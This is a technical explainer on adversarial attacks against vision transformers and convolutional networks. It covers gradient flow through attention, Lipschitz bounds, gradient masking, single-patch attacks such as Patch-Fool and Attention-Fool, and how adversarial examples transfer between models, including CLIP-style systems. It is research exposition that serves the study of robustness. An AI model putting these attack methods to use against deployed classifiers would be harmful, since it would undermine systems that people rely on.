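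Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, found a similar imbalance in trained models. In ViTs and DeiTs (vision transformers that need less training data), the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times weaker than the gradient through the values. They concluded that an attack such as PGD treats the attention weights as practically constant and focuses on the content. The sign step makes this worse because the attacker takes the sign only after adding the two gradients, so the weaker one can reverse the sign only where the stronger one is close to zero.

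The figure of 20 is a rough median from a single photograph, so any heads in which the attention-weight path is strong would not show up in it. Lovisotto and colleagues also divided by the sum of each token's attention weights, which is always 1, so they did not compare the two paths for individual pairs of tokens. The last column of the table shows how different that comparison can be for a token that receives little attention.

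### From the loss to the pixels

If attention were the only route, saturated heads in a few layers could leave an attacker with little gradient to follow. The skip connection around the block prevents this:

$$Z_{\text{out}} = Z + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(Z))$$

Here "norm" is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token to a standard size before the attention heads use it. The derivative of $Z$ with respect to itself is 1, so the gradient at the block's output passes to its input unchanged, and the attention block adds its own contribution. In the two-token example without normalisation, a skip connection would raise the derivative for $z_1$ from 1.124 to 2.124. The derivative for $z_2$ would stay at 0.072, because the connection links each token only to itself.

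In a ViT, the classifier reads only the class token, so the gradient starts at a token that has no pixels of its own. Skip connections can carry the gradient down all 12 layers, but only along the class token, and the MLP blocks also process each token separately. The gradient must therefore pass through attention at least once to reach a pixel.

Content can move between tokens in any layer. Content from a patch of fur can reach the class token directly in layer 12, or it can move to a neighbouring patch in layer 3 and from there to the class token in layer 8. In Do and Thai's formula, everything that crosses from one token to a different one is multiplied by the attention weight between them, on both the value path and the attention-weight path. A patch that no other token attends to therefore gets almost no gradient, however the attacker computes it.

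The last step is the patch embedding, which turned the 768 numbers of each patch into a token. If $x_p$ is the row of pixel values in patch $p$, $E$ the learned embedding matrix and $b_p$ the list that marks the patch's position, then

$$z_p = x_p E + b_p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_p}\, E^T$$

The position list adds nothing to the input gradient because it doesn't depend on the pixels. Every pixel belongs to one patch, so its gradient comes from one token gradient, multiplied by the matrix $E$ that the model uses for every patch. The 196 token gradients, with 768 entries each, become the 150,528 entries of the input gradient.

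Every operation on this route is differentiable. Many convolutional networks are less smooth, because they use an activation function with a kink at zero.

### How one patch reaches every token

Softmax never gives a weight of zero, so a change to one patch affects all 197 tokens in the first attention block. The patch's value vector contributes to every token's output, and its key vector affects its score with every query.

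Changing a patch's value has a limited effect on other tokens, because those that attend little to the patch take little of its content. Changing its key can remove that limit. Lovisotto and colleagues describe a head in which the queries form one cluster and the keys form another, some distance away. If an attacker moves one key towards the queries, its attention score with every query rises at once, and nearly every token may end up taking its content from that one patch.

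They tested this in an artificial head with random tokens, where the attacker could change only the first token. The attack counted as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave that token a weight of 0.99 or more. The attacker needed a smaller change when the query and key matrices were larger, when the tokens were longer, or when the tokens' average was further from zero. Trained models meet at least the first condition. In the first layer of ViT-Base, the product of the query and key matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training. The factor falls to about 5 by the sixth layer, so the early layers look more exposed.

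The gradient may not reveal this weakness. In the two-token example with the scores multiplied by 10, the derivative for $z_2$ is −0.0004, which suggests that raising $z_2$ would have almost no effect. But if $z_2$ rises from 0 to 2, its score becomes 20, against 10 for $z_1$. Token 1 then attends almost entirely to $z_2$, and its output doubles from 1 to 2. An attacker who follows the gradient from the starting point would miss this. Lovisotto and colleagues avoid the problem by maximising the scores before softmax flattens them.

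Their attacker could replace everything inside a small square of the image, which can move a token much further than a change of 8/255 per pixel value. Under the smaller limit, how easily an attacker can redirect a head's attention depends on how close the head already is to switching from one token to another.

### How sensitive can attention be?

A function's Lipschitz constant, a measure of its sensitivity, is the smallest number $K$ such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most $K$ times that distance. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, for a linear or convolutional layer, $K$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Once training ends, that factor is the same for every input image.

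Attention has no such constant if its tokens can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved. The argument rests on a token that equals zero. Take three scalar tokens, 0, $R$ and $-R$, again with all projections set to 1. The first token's query is zero, so all its scores are zero and it gives each token a weight of 1/3. Its output is the average, which is also zero. If the attacker raises the first token by a tiny amount $\eta$, its scores become roughly 0, $\eta R$ and $-\eta R$, and attention tips towards the token at $R$. The derivative of the output is

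$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2R^2}{3}$$

The 1/3 comes from the value path. The other term, the variance of the three tokens, comes from the attention-weight path. The derivative is 1 when $R = 1$, 67 when $R = 10$ and 6,667 when $R = 100$, so no fixed $K$ can bound it for all $R$. Attention is perfectly uniform in this example, so the gradient through the attention-weight path can be very large even when attention is uniform.

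The growth comes from the tokens, not from softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's output changes by at most half as much as the scores do, and confirms this on attention scores from three sizes of ViT. A larger $R$ makes the scores respond more strongly to the attacker's change and makes each shift of attention move the output further, which together give the factor of $R^2$.

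But pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a function with a continuous derivative has a finite Lipschitz constant on a closed, bounded set like this one. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) makes the same point about transformers in general, since real input spaces are finite. Layer normalisation adds a second limit by fixing the range of token sizes in every layer, whatever the pixel values. Kim and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that a tiny change to a photograph can have an unlimited effect on a ViT. As they point out, though, we can't infer the constant's size from the fact that it is finite.

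Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can be. For $n$ tokens no longer than $R$, the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert W^V\rVert \sqrt{\lVert B\rVert^2 R^4(4n+1) + n}, \qquad B = \frac{W^Q (W^K)^T}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The double bars stand for the largest stretching factor of a matrix. If both factors are 1 and there are 197 tokens, the limit is about 54 for tokens of length 1 and about 4,900 for tokens of length 10. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. In a ViT, the image and patch size fix the number of tokens, so the length of the tokens and the learned matrices matter more.

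These are worst cases. Castin and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of attention layers in BERT, a language model, on passages from *Alice in Wonderland*. Sensitivity grew with roughly the fourth root of the number of tokens, so it increased about 1.4 times when the passage was four times as long. On tokens constructed to be difficult, it grew with the square root, so the same increase in length doubled it. But they put those tokens directly into the attention layer. An attacker can usually control only pixels or words, and may find no input that produces such tokens.

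They also proved that if all the tokens grow together, the attention-weight path disappears for almost every arrangement of tokens, leaving only the value path. The scores grow with the square of the tokens' size, so softmax saturates and its derivative shrinks exponentially, much faster than $R^2$ grows. The tenfold increase in the two-token example has the same effect on a small scale. Kim and colleagues' example is one of the rare exceptions, because the first token's scores stay tied however large $R$ becomes. Very high sensitivity therefore needs both large tokens and a near tie for the highest attention score.

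A saturated head can still be sensitive through the value path. If all 197 tokens attend only to the same patch, a change in that patch's value appears in full in all 197 outputs, so its Euclidean norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{197}$, or about 14, before the value matrix has any effect. Similarly, for training gradients, *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) proves that when each token attends to only one other, the upper bound on the value matrix's gradient is largest, while the bounds for the query and key matrices are smallest.

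Yudin and colleagues built both effects into a bound that depends on the actual attention weights:

$$\lVert W^V\rVert\Big(\lVert A\rVert + 2\,\lVert Z\rVert^2\,\lVert B\rVert \max_i \lVert M_i\rVert\Big)$$

Here $M_i$ is the softmax derivative for token $i$, so $\lVert A\rVert$ accounts for the value path and the rest of the bound accounts for the attention-weight path. On 5,000 ImageNet images, this bound was tighter than earlier ones throughout a large ViT. They then trained ViT-Base with a penalty on large softmax derivatives, which pushes attention towards either a single token or an even spread across tokens. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy against four-step PGD at 4/255 rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

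This suggests that the attention-weight path contributes to a transformer's vulnerability, but it doesn't show how much. A penalty that flattens softmax also weakens the gradient that PGD follows, so some of the gain may come from making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. Under the stronger AutoAttack, with a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%.

Lipschitz results also can't show that attention is worse than convolution. If the correct class leads by a margin $m$, and that lead has a Lipschitz constant $K$, no change shorter than $m/K$ can alter the label. A small $K$ can therefore prove that an image is safe, but a large $K$ doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists nearby. The bounds for whole networks are also very loose. As Luo and colleagues note, adding a skip connection to a block with constant $K$ gives it a bound of $1+K$. Even if each of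 ViT-Base's 24 attention and MLP blocks had a constant of 1, the product of their bounds would be $2^{24}$, or almost 17 million.

Convolutional networks have finite Lipschitz constants even on unbounded inputs, yet attackers have fooled them since 2013. Whether transformers are easier to fool depends on how trained models behave near real images, which these worst-case bounds don't determine.

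## Does attention make a transformer easier to fool than a convolutional network?

An attacker who has a model's weights and an ordinary perturbation budget can fool an undefended transformer or convolutional network on almost any image. Mahmood and colleagues showed this with six white-box attacks on vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models. BiT models are ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million images. The transformers had the same pretraining, so comparing them with BiT models helps separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of extra data.

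Each attack started from 1,000 images that the model already classified correctly, with a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. These are the ImageNet results for one large model of each kind:

| Robust accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 27.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 (convolutional) | 60.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 18.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

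On CIFAR-10, some transformers kept up to 5.9% accuracy under PGD and MI-FGSM, but APGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack again reduced every model's accuracy to zero.

With FGSM alone, the BiT model would have seemed far harder to fool than the transformer, but twenty steps of PGD reduced both models' accuracy to zero. The perturbation budget was too large to show which model would have failed first at a smaller one.

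### The early lead for transformers

Two other studies from 2021 used much smaller budgets, and both found transformers ahead. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, allowed each pixel value to change by one grey level, or 1/255. They ran eight steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ViTs and ResNets that had trained on the same data:

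| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101x1 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only (1.3 million images) | 14.3% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet-21K first | 10.3% | 10.5% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| JFT-300M first (300 million images) | 5.4% | 8.1% | 19.7% | 19.5% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-B/16 kept seven times as much accuracy under attack as the ResNet it was compared with. When trained on the largest dataset, it fell behind that ResNet, and the larger ViT only matched its own ResNet counterpart. Extra data helped both ResNets and hurt ViT-B/16, so ViT-B/16's lead in the first row can't be a fixed property of attention.

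The paired models also differ in size, with 86 million parameters in ViT-B/16 and 45 million in ResNet-101x1. The attack was also weak, since eight steps of one-eighth of a grey level only just reach the edge of the budget. The models' ranking could depend on the attack too. In the larger pair with ImageNet-21K training, the ResNet led under FGSM by 44.4% to 40.5%, but the ViT led under PGD.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested many more models and included AutoAttack. At a budget of 0.001, ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% accuracy and the smaller ViT-S/16 kept 48.1%, while the best of the older convolutional networks kept 21.6%. At 0.01, every model was at or near zero.

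A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level. Rounding the pixels to whole levels, as an ordinary image file requires, would erase the change. The result is evidence about the shape of the loss close to an image, but an attacker who has to submit normal files couldn't use these examples.

Shao and colleagues traced the transformer's lead to its resistance to the fine detail in perturbations. They split finished PGD perturbations into a coarse part, which varies slowly across the image, and a fine part. At a perturbation size of 0.01, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy against the fine part alone, while a ResNet-50 variant kept 3.3%. The transformer had no advantage against the coarse part alone, with 55.8% accuracy compared with the ResNet's 59.0%. Because they filtered the perturbations after the attack, the test doesn't show how much damage an attack designed to use only coarse patterns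 could do.

It's also unclear whether attention accounts for any added robustness. MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches but mixes them without attention, kept 34.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001, more than any convolutional network in the study. T2T-ViT-14, which merges neighbouring tokens before its ordinary transformer layers, kept only 12.9%. Training mattered as much as design. A ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss, kept 59.8%, 20 points more than the standard ViT-B/16.

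One of their results can't be explained by a weak attack, because it comes from randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which guarantees with high probability that no change below a certain l2 distance will alter the label. At a distance of 0.5, the guarantee covered 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16, 26.8% for ResNet-50 and 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network with many design choices taken from transformers. But the guarantee applies to a combined system in which a separate network first removes the noise. In that system, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of noisy images correctly and ResNet-50 only 47.8%, so much of the gap may reflect tolerance of random noise.

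### What happens when the training matches?

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that the early studies compared models of different sizes with different training. They trained DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with 25 million, on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data. Their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.001, DeiT-S was only slightly more accurate, at 22.1% compared with 17.8%. With a limit of 4/255, both models scored zero.

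The comparison of the designs at 4/255 used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated afresh as it trains. At first, DeiT-S learned almost nothing this way and had about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Its usual training recipe already distorts and blends the images heavily, and adding adversarial changes made them too hard to learn from. Phasing in the distortions over the first ten passes through the training data raised accuracy to about 44%.

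ResNet-50 trailed DeiT-S by nine points under AutoAttack until Bai and colleagues changed its activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. ResNets normally use ReLU, which has a kink at zero, while transformers use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

| After adversarial training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
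| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

A component unrelated to attention accounted for the whole gap. This is the most direct evidence that attention has little effect on how easily a model is fooled by small changes spread over every pixel, though it covers only one pair of small models.

Training models the same way isn't necessarily fair, however, because a shared recipe may suit one model better than another. Shao and colleagues had used each designer's published weights for this reason. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, point out that Bai and colleagues cut DeiT's schedule from 300 passes to 100 and dropped some of its usual techniques, which made it perform well below its best.

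In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack at 0.001 on the official versions of the same two models. DeiT-S kept 51.9% and ResNet-50 kept 25.4%, so the full recipe seems to have more than doubled the transformer's score. Figures from different groups don't always agree, though. For Swin-S, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, Shao and colleagues measured 7.9% under AutoAttack at 0.001, while Fu and colleagues measured 43.3%. That difference is larger than DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50.

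Of the official models, DeiT-S is more resistant to very faint changes, but there is little reason to think attention itself causes that resistance.

### Gradients that fail inside the attention block

A transformer might also look robust because its gradients are misleading. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argue that this happens in ordinary ViTs, even when nobody has tried to hide the gradients, and that it weakens standard attacks such as PGD.

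Jain and Dutta blame floating-point underflow, which occurs when a number is too small for the computer to store. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a token whose score trails the highest by 200 should get an attention weight of about $10^{-87}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and the softmax derivative for that token also becomes exactly zero. In the last block of a normally trained ViT-B/16, they found gaps in the hundreds between the two highest scores.

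Their remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor $\lambda$ before softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a gap of 200 shrinks to 2, and gradient flows through the attention weights again. Different blocks need different factors, so the method, Adaptive Attention Scaling, searches for one per block. The search takes ten gradient steps to maximize the distance between the rescaled model's internal features and the original's. An ordinary attack then runs on the rescaled model.

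The tests used ViT-B/16 models that had undergone adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255. GAMA is a stronger attack related to PGD, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Robust accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | PGD with rescaling | GAMA | GAMA with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 29.0% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 29.8% | 26.1% | 28.1% | 25.6% |

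Even with 1,000 steps, plain PGD lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 less than the rescaled attack did. A second check used perturbation budgets so large that any working attack should succeed on every image. Plain 20-step PGD still failed on some images at 100/255, while the rescaled attack reached zero robust accuracy at about 60/255.

These checks are good evidence that plain PGD was missing adversarial examples, but underflow is probably not the main reason. In exact arithmetic, the attention weights lost to underflow would still be around $10^{-87}$, far too small to change the sign of any entry in the input gradient. Rescaling more likely helps because it takes softmax out of saturation. Saturation weakens the gradient through the attention weights long before any number rounds to zero.

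Some of the measured drop may also come from changing the model. Jain and Dutta report that rescaling lowers clean accuracy, by up to 0.4 points in these tests, which suggests that they measured robust accuracy on the rescaled model too. An attacker, however, needs examples that fool the original model. In another of their results, setting $\lambda$ to 0.0001 in every block lowered the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy by 1.2 points, although this setting would shrink even a gap of 1,000 to 0.1 and leave attention nearly uniform. That drop is surprisingly small if the model depends on where it attends.

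AutoAttack already finds most of the adversarial examples that PGD misses. On another CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 59.1% under plain PGD, 54.2% under rescaled PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack without rescaling. Using the rescaling during adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 56.6%, as one would expect if weak gradients had been producing weak training examples.

Gradient masking therefore inflates robustness results based on PGD alone, but it doesn't explain the early lead for transformers. When Shao and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.001, robust accuracy fell by 9 points for ViT-B/16 and 15 points for their ResNet-50 variant.

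### Attacks that concentrate on one patch

The attacks so far make faint changes across the whole image. Two groups instead let the attacker set the pixels in one small square to any value, expecting attention to spread the damage to the rest of the image. A 16-by-16-pixel square fills exactly one ViT patch, or 1/196 of a 224-by-224 image.

Measured by Euclidean (l2) distance, this change can be only slightly larger than the usual one. Moving all 768 values in the square by half their range gives a distance of about 14, while moving all 150,528 values in the image by 8/255 gives about 12. The main difference is that a person can see the square. Neither group required the change to be invisible, so their results apply more to stickers, damaged sensors and similar cases than to hidden tampering.

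Fu and colleagues' Patch-Fool attack first picks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over all heads and tokens. It then changes that patch over 250 steps to increase the cross-entropy loss and, in the attack's full form, the attention the patch receives from other tokens. When the gradients for these two aims point in opposing directions, the attack removes the part of the attention gradient that would lower the cross-entropy loss.

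That correction was essential. On DeiT-B, attacking with cross-entropy alone left a robust accuracy of 22.1%. Adding the attention term without the correction made the attack much weaker, leaving 63.5%, and adding it with the correction left 19.0%.

The main comparison used cross-entropy loss alone for the attack, and used attention only to choose the patch. ResNets have no attention weights, so Fu and colleagues chose the patch with the largest input gradients. Attacking one patch reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The larger models were almost equal after one patch, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152, but a second patch reduced them to 1.3% and 7.4%. Attacking a random patch was nearly as harmful to DeiT-S as attacking the most attended one, leaving 7.4% accuracy. In these tests, transformers were vulnerable to a rewritten patch, but the attacker hardly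 needed to target attention to exploit that weakness.

Lovisotto and colleagues target attention more directly. Their attack, Attention-Fool, raises the pre-softmax attention scores between the queries and the attacked patch's key. It targets all heads and layers at once, using a smooth maximum so that it can concentrate on the heads whose scores are easiest to raise. To make heads comparable, it first rescales their queries and keys to an average length of 1. One version raises the scores for every query, and another only for the class token's query.

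They fixed the square in the top left corner and ran 250 steps of PGD with momentum on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Robust accuracy | Clean images | Cross-entropy only | With class-token attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 224 by 224 pixels | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 by 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 224 by 224 pixels | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |

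The square covers just 0.17% of each larger image. The attention term helped in most cases, but better optimisation also mattered. Cross-entropy alone, without momentum, left ViT-B at 13.5%. Adding the attention term lowered this to 2.6%, and adding momentum helped about as much.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried Patch-Fool's attention term in their set-up, without its method for choosing the patch. This left ViT-B at 17.5%, a less effective attack than momentum PGD with no attention term. They think this is because the term uses attention weights after softmax, where saturation has already weakened the gradient.

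Placing the square in the corner makes ResNet-50 look more robust than it is. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a square in the centre could hurt a convolutional network more, and in Fu and colleagues' tests ResNet-50 kept only 24.0% accuracy when the attacker chose the position. The transformers still did worse in most of these comparisons, but by less than the corner results suggest.

The clearest evidence that attention can spread the effect of an attack comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues put a 64-by-64-pixel square near one corner of 100 street and household scenes and tried to make the detector miss objects elsewhere. They measured mean average precision, which reflects both finding objects and locating them correctly, and excluded objects mostly under the square. On one version of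 DETR, the score fell from 54.4 to 31.8 when the attack used only cross-entropy, and to 2.1 when it added a term targeting attention in the first transformer layer. The attention term alone worked just as well on that version, but on another it was much weaker and left a score of 29.5. They did not test a purely convolutional detector for comparison.

Training can change the ranking for patches too. Bai and colleagues used an attack that pastes four textured patches over as much as 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, the reverse of the Patch-Fool result. DeiT-S had trained on images with pieces of other images pasted in (CutMix), and ResNet-50 hadn't. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix and another set of random distortions raised its accuracy under the attack to 52.4%.

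### The answer for each kind of perturbation

Fu and colleagues varied the strength and spread of the change while keeping the same two models, and the ranking reversed:

| Permitted change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, each value by up to 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One patch, each value by up to 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One patch, no limit on values | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.6% | 0.2% |

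The last two rows involve almost the same number of pixels. These pixels harm the transformer more than the convolutional network when they are packed into one patch, and the reverse is true when they are scattered over the image.

Transformers with their usual training are often harder to fool than convolutional networks when an attack changes every pixel by about one grey level or less, though large-scale pre-training can remove this advantage. At four grey levels (4/255) and above, both designs fail completely without a defence, and the one closely matched pair was equally robust after adversarial training. A strong change confined to a single patch usually fools the transformer more easily. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets to rotations and shifts of the whole image, while ViTs with 32-pixel patches were less robust.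 The convolutional networks in these comparisons are no newer than ConvNeXt, from 2022, so the rankings may not hold for later models.

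## When does an example made on one model fool another?

An adversarial example transfers if the change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's loss far enough to alter the label. The straight-line approximation behind FGSM gives a simple condition for this. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the surrogate's and the target's input gradients for the same image. If an attacker moves the image a small Euclidean distance $r$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss changes by about

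$$r\,\lVert g_T\rVert\,\cos(g_S, g_T)$$

The cosine measures how well the gradients align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The length of $g_T$ measures how sensitive the target is. The attacker can't change that sensitivity, so they need a surrogate whose gradient aligns with the target's.

For a sign step, the target's loss changes by $\epsilon \sum_i g_{T,i}\,\text{sign}(g_{S,i})$. Pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign increase the loss, and the others reduce it. If the signs agree on a share $p$ of the target's total absolute gradient, the loss rises by $2p-1$ times as much as in a white-box attack. The attack therefore has a fifth of the white-box effect when $p$ is 60% and no effect when $p$ is 50%.

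In the earlier example of a linear model with a score of 4 for "panda", a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers the score by 4.7. A transferred attack therefore brings the score to zero only if the two models' gradients have the same sign on 92% of the pixel values. With a budget of 16/255, 71% is enough, which helps explain why transfer studies tend to use the larger budget. Two unrelated gradients would agree on 50%, give or take about 0.1 percentage points, so 71% agreement would mean that the models have a lot in common.

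The estimate is less reliable for iterated attacks, because the two models' gradients can drift apart along the way.

### Measuring the alignment

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this alignment in four models that match pictures with captions. Two were versions of CLIP, which encodes images and text separately. One uses a transformer as its image encoder, and the other uses a convolutional network. The other two models, ALBEF and TCL, let image and text interact more closely. The attack is designed to push a picture's representation away from its caption's, so that a search returns the wrong match.

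Yu and colleagues used the transformer version of CLIP as the surrogate and made perturbations from three inputs: the original photograph, random noise redrawn at every step, and the average of all the images in the dataset. They then added each perturbation to the photograph. Perturbations made from noise or the average image still worked on the surrogate but lost much of their effect on ALBEF and TCL. They transferred better to the convolutional CLIP.

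The cosine similarities between the surrogate's gradients and the targets' followed the same pattern. The surrogate's gradient aligned better with those of ALBEF and TCL when the input was the original photograph than when it was noise or the average image. On those two nearly meaningless inputs, it aligned better with the gradient of the convolutional CLIP than with those of ALBEF or TCL. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of every adversarial direction comes from the surrogate's own characteristics, and that this part transfers mainly to closely related models.

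Their method, DeBias-Attack, tries to remove that part. It computes the usual gradient $g_m$ and a reference gradient $g_r$, taken at the photograph after adding a perturbation made from a noisy average image. If the two point in broadly the same direction, it subtracts most of their overlap:

$$d = g_m - 0.9\,\frac{g_m \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

Yu and colleagues prove that, to first order, this subtraction raises the target's loss if $g_r$ points against the target's gradient. But their proof doesn't hold the length of the update fixed. Under a fixed budget, the subtraction can help even if $g_r$ is orthogonal to the target's gradient, because less of the budget goes to a direction that doesn't affect the target. For example, suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's gradient lies along the first axis, so the cosine between them is 0.6. Removing 90% of the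 second component leaves (3, 0.4) and raises the cosine to 0.99.

With ALBEF as the surrogate, the subtraction raised the success rate on the transformer CLIP from 56.9% to 70.1% when the task was to find the caption for a picture. On TCL, which is more similar to ALBEF, it lowered the rate from 93.3% to 91.9%. This pattern would be expected if the method removes something that similar models share. The benefit of subtracting exactly 90% of the overlap may be partly luck, though, because subtracting all of it cut the rate on CLIP to 63.9%, a surprisingly large drop for such a small change.

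A second check compared the final perturbation with a simpler one that followed only the uncorrected gradient. The average cosine between their difference and the target's gradient was only 0.0082 for TCL, 0.0011 for the transformer CLIP and 0.0008 for the convolutional CLIP. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a random direction typically gives a cosine of about 0.0026 in size, although averaging over many images can reveal a smaller effect. The final perturbation still gave a higher loss than the simpler one on 99.1% of images for TCL and on more than 75% for each CLIP model. However, it also used a second gradient at each step, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

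### Families of models

Mahmood and colleagues compared transfer within and between families of image classifiers. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, attacked one model, and counted how many of the resulting examples fooled the other. They tried FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM and kept the best result. These are their ImageNet results with a budget of about 16/255:

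| Source of the examples | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| BiT-152x4 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 28.0% | – | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | 86.7% |
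| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% | – |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the rows and columns, but the caption and the worked examples agree that each row is a source.)

Examples made on one ViT fooled the other about 90% of the time, and examples transferred between the two ResNets almost as often. Between model families, the rate ranged from 7.6% to 55.3%. On CIFAR-10, examples from ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 88.9% of the time, nearly as often as examples from a separately trained ViT-L/16 (89.6%).

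Examples sometimes transfer poorly even within a model family. Those made on either BiT model rarely fooled the other. Examples from a version of ViT-L/16 that takes 512-by-512-pixel images fooled the 224-pixel version only 43.4% of the time. Input size may also explain some of the poor transfer between the BiT models, because the larger one takes 512-pixel images.

The ViT and BiT models had the same pretraining, yet BiT examples transferred worse to ViTs than ResNet examples did, so shared training data doesn't explain the pattern. The architecture doesn't make the gap inevitable either, because an attention layer can in principle reproduce a convolution. Mahmood and colleagues conjecture that trained ViTs don't do this in practice. They support this with plots of how each model's predicted label changes as an image moves along the gradient or in a random direction. The plots look different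 for each model family, but they cover only one image per dataset.

### Why transfer is lopsided

ViT-L/16 examples fooled BiT-50x1 40.0% of the time, but BiT-50x1 examples fooled ViT-L/16 only 8.4% of the time. Cosine similarity can't fully explain this gap because it is the same in both directions. Overfitting during repeated steps can't fully explain it either, because the full results in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* show almost the same gap for single-step FGSM (36.3% and 8.4%).

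White-box FGSM left an accuracy of 27.9% on ViT-L/16 and 28.7% on BiT-50x1, so the two models are about equally sensitive to their own gradients. Any difference in how well attacks transfer in each direction is therefore unlikely to come from one target being more sensitive.

Sign steps are another possible explanation. Suppose three pixel values have gradient entries of (5, 1, 1) in model A and (1, −1, −1) in model B. The cosine between the gradients is 1/3 in both directions. A sign step on A raises all three values, which changes B's loss by $1-1-1=-1$ unit, so it makes B more confident in the right answer. A sign step on B raises the first value and lowers the others, which changes A's loss by $5-1-1=3$ units. Examples from B therefore transfer to A, but not the other way round. Mahmood and colleagues didn't compare the gradients themselves, so it isn't known whether this happens between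 ViTs and BiT models. The curvature of the loss over a step as large as 16/255 could also matter.

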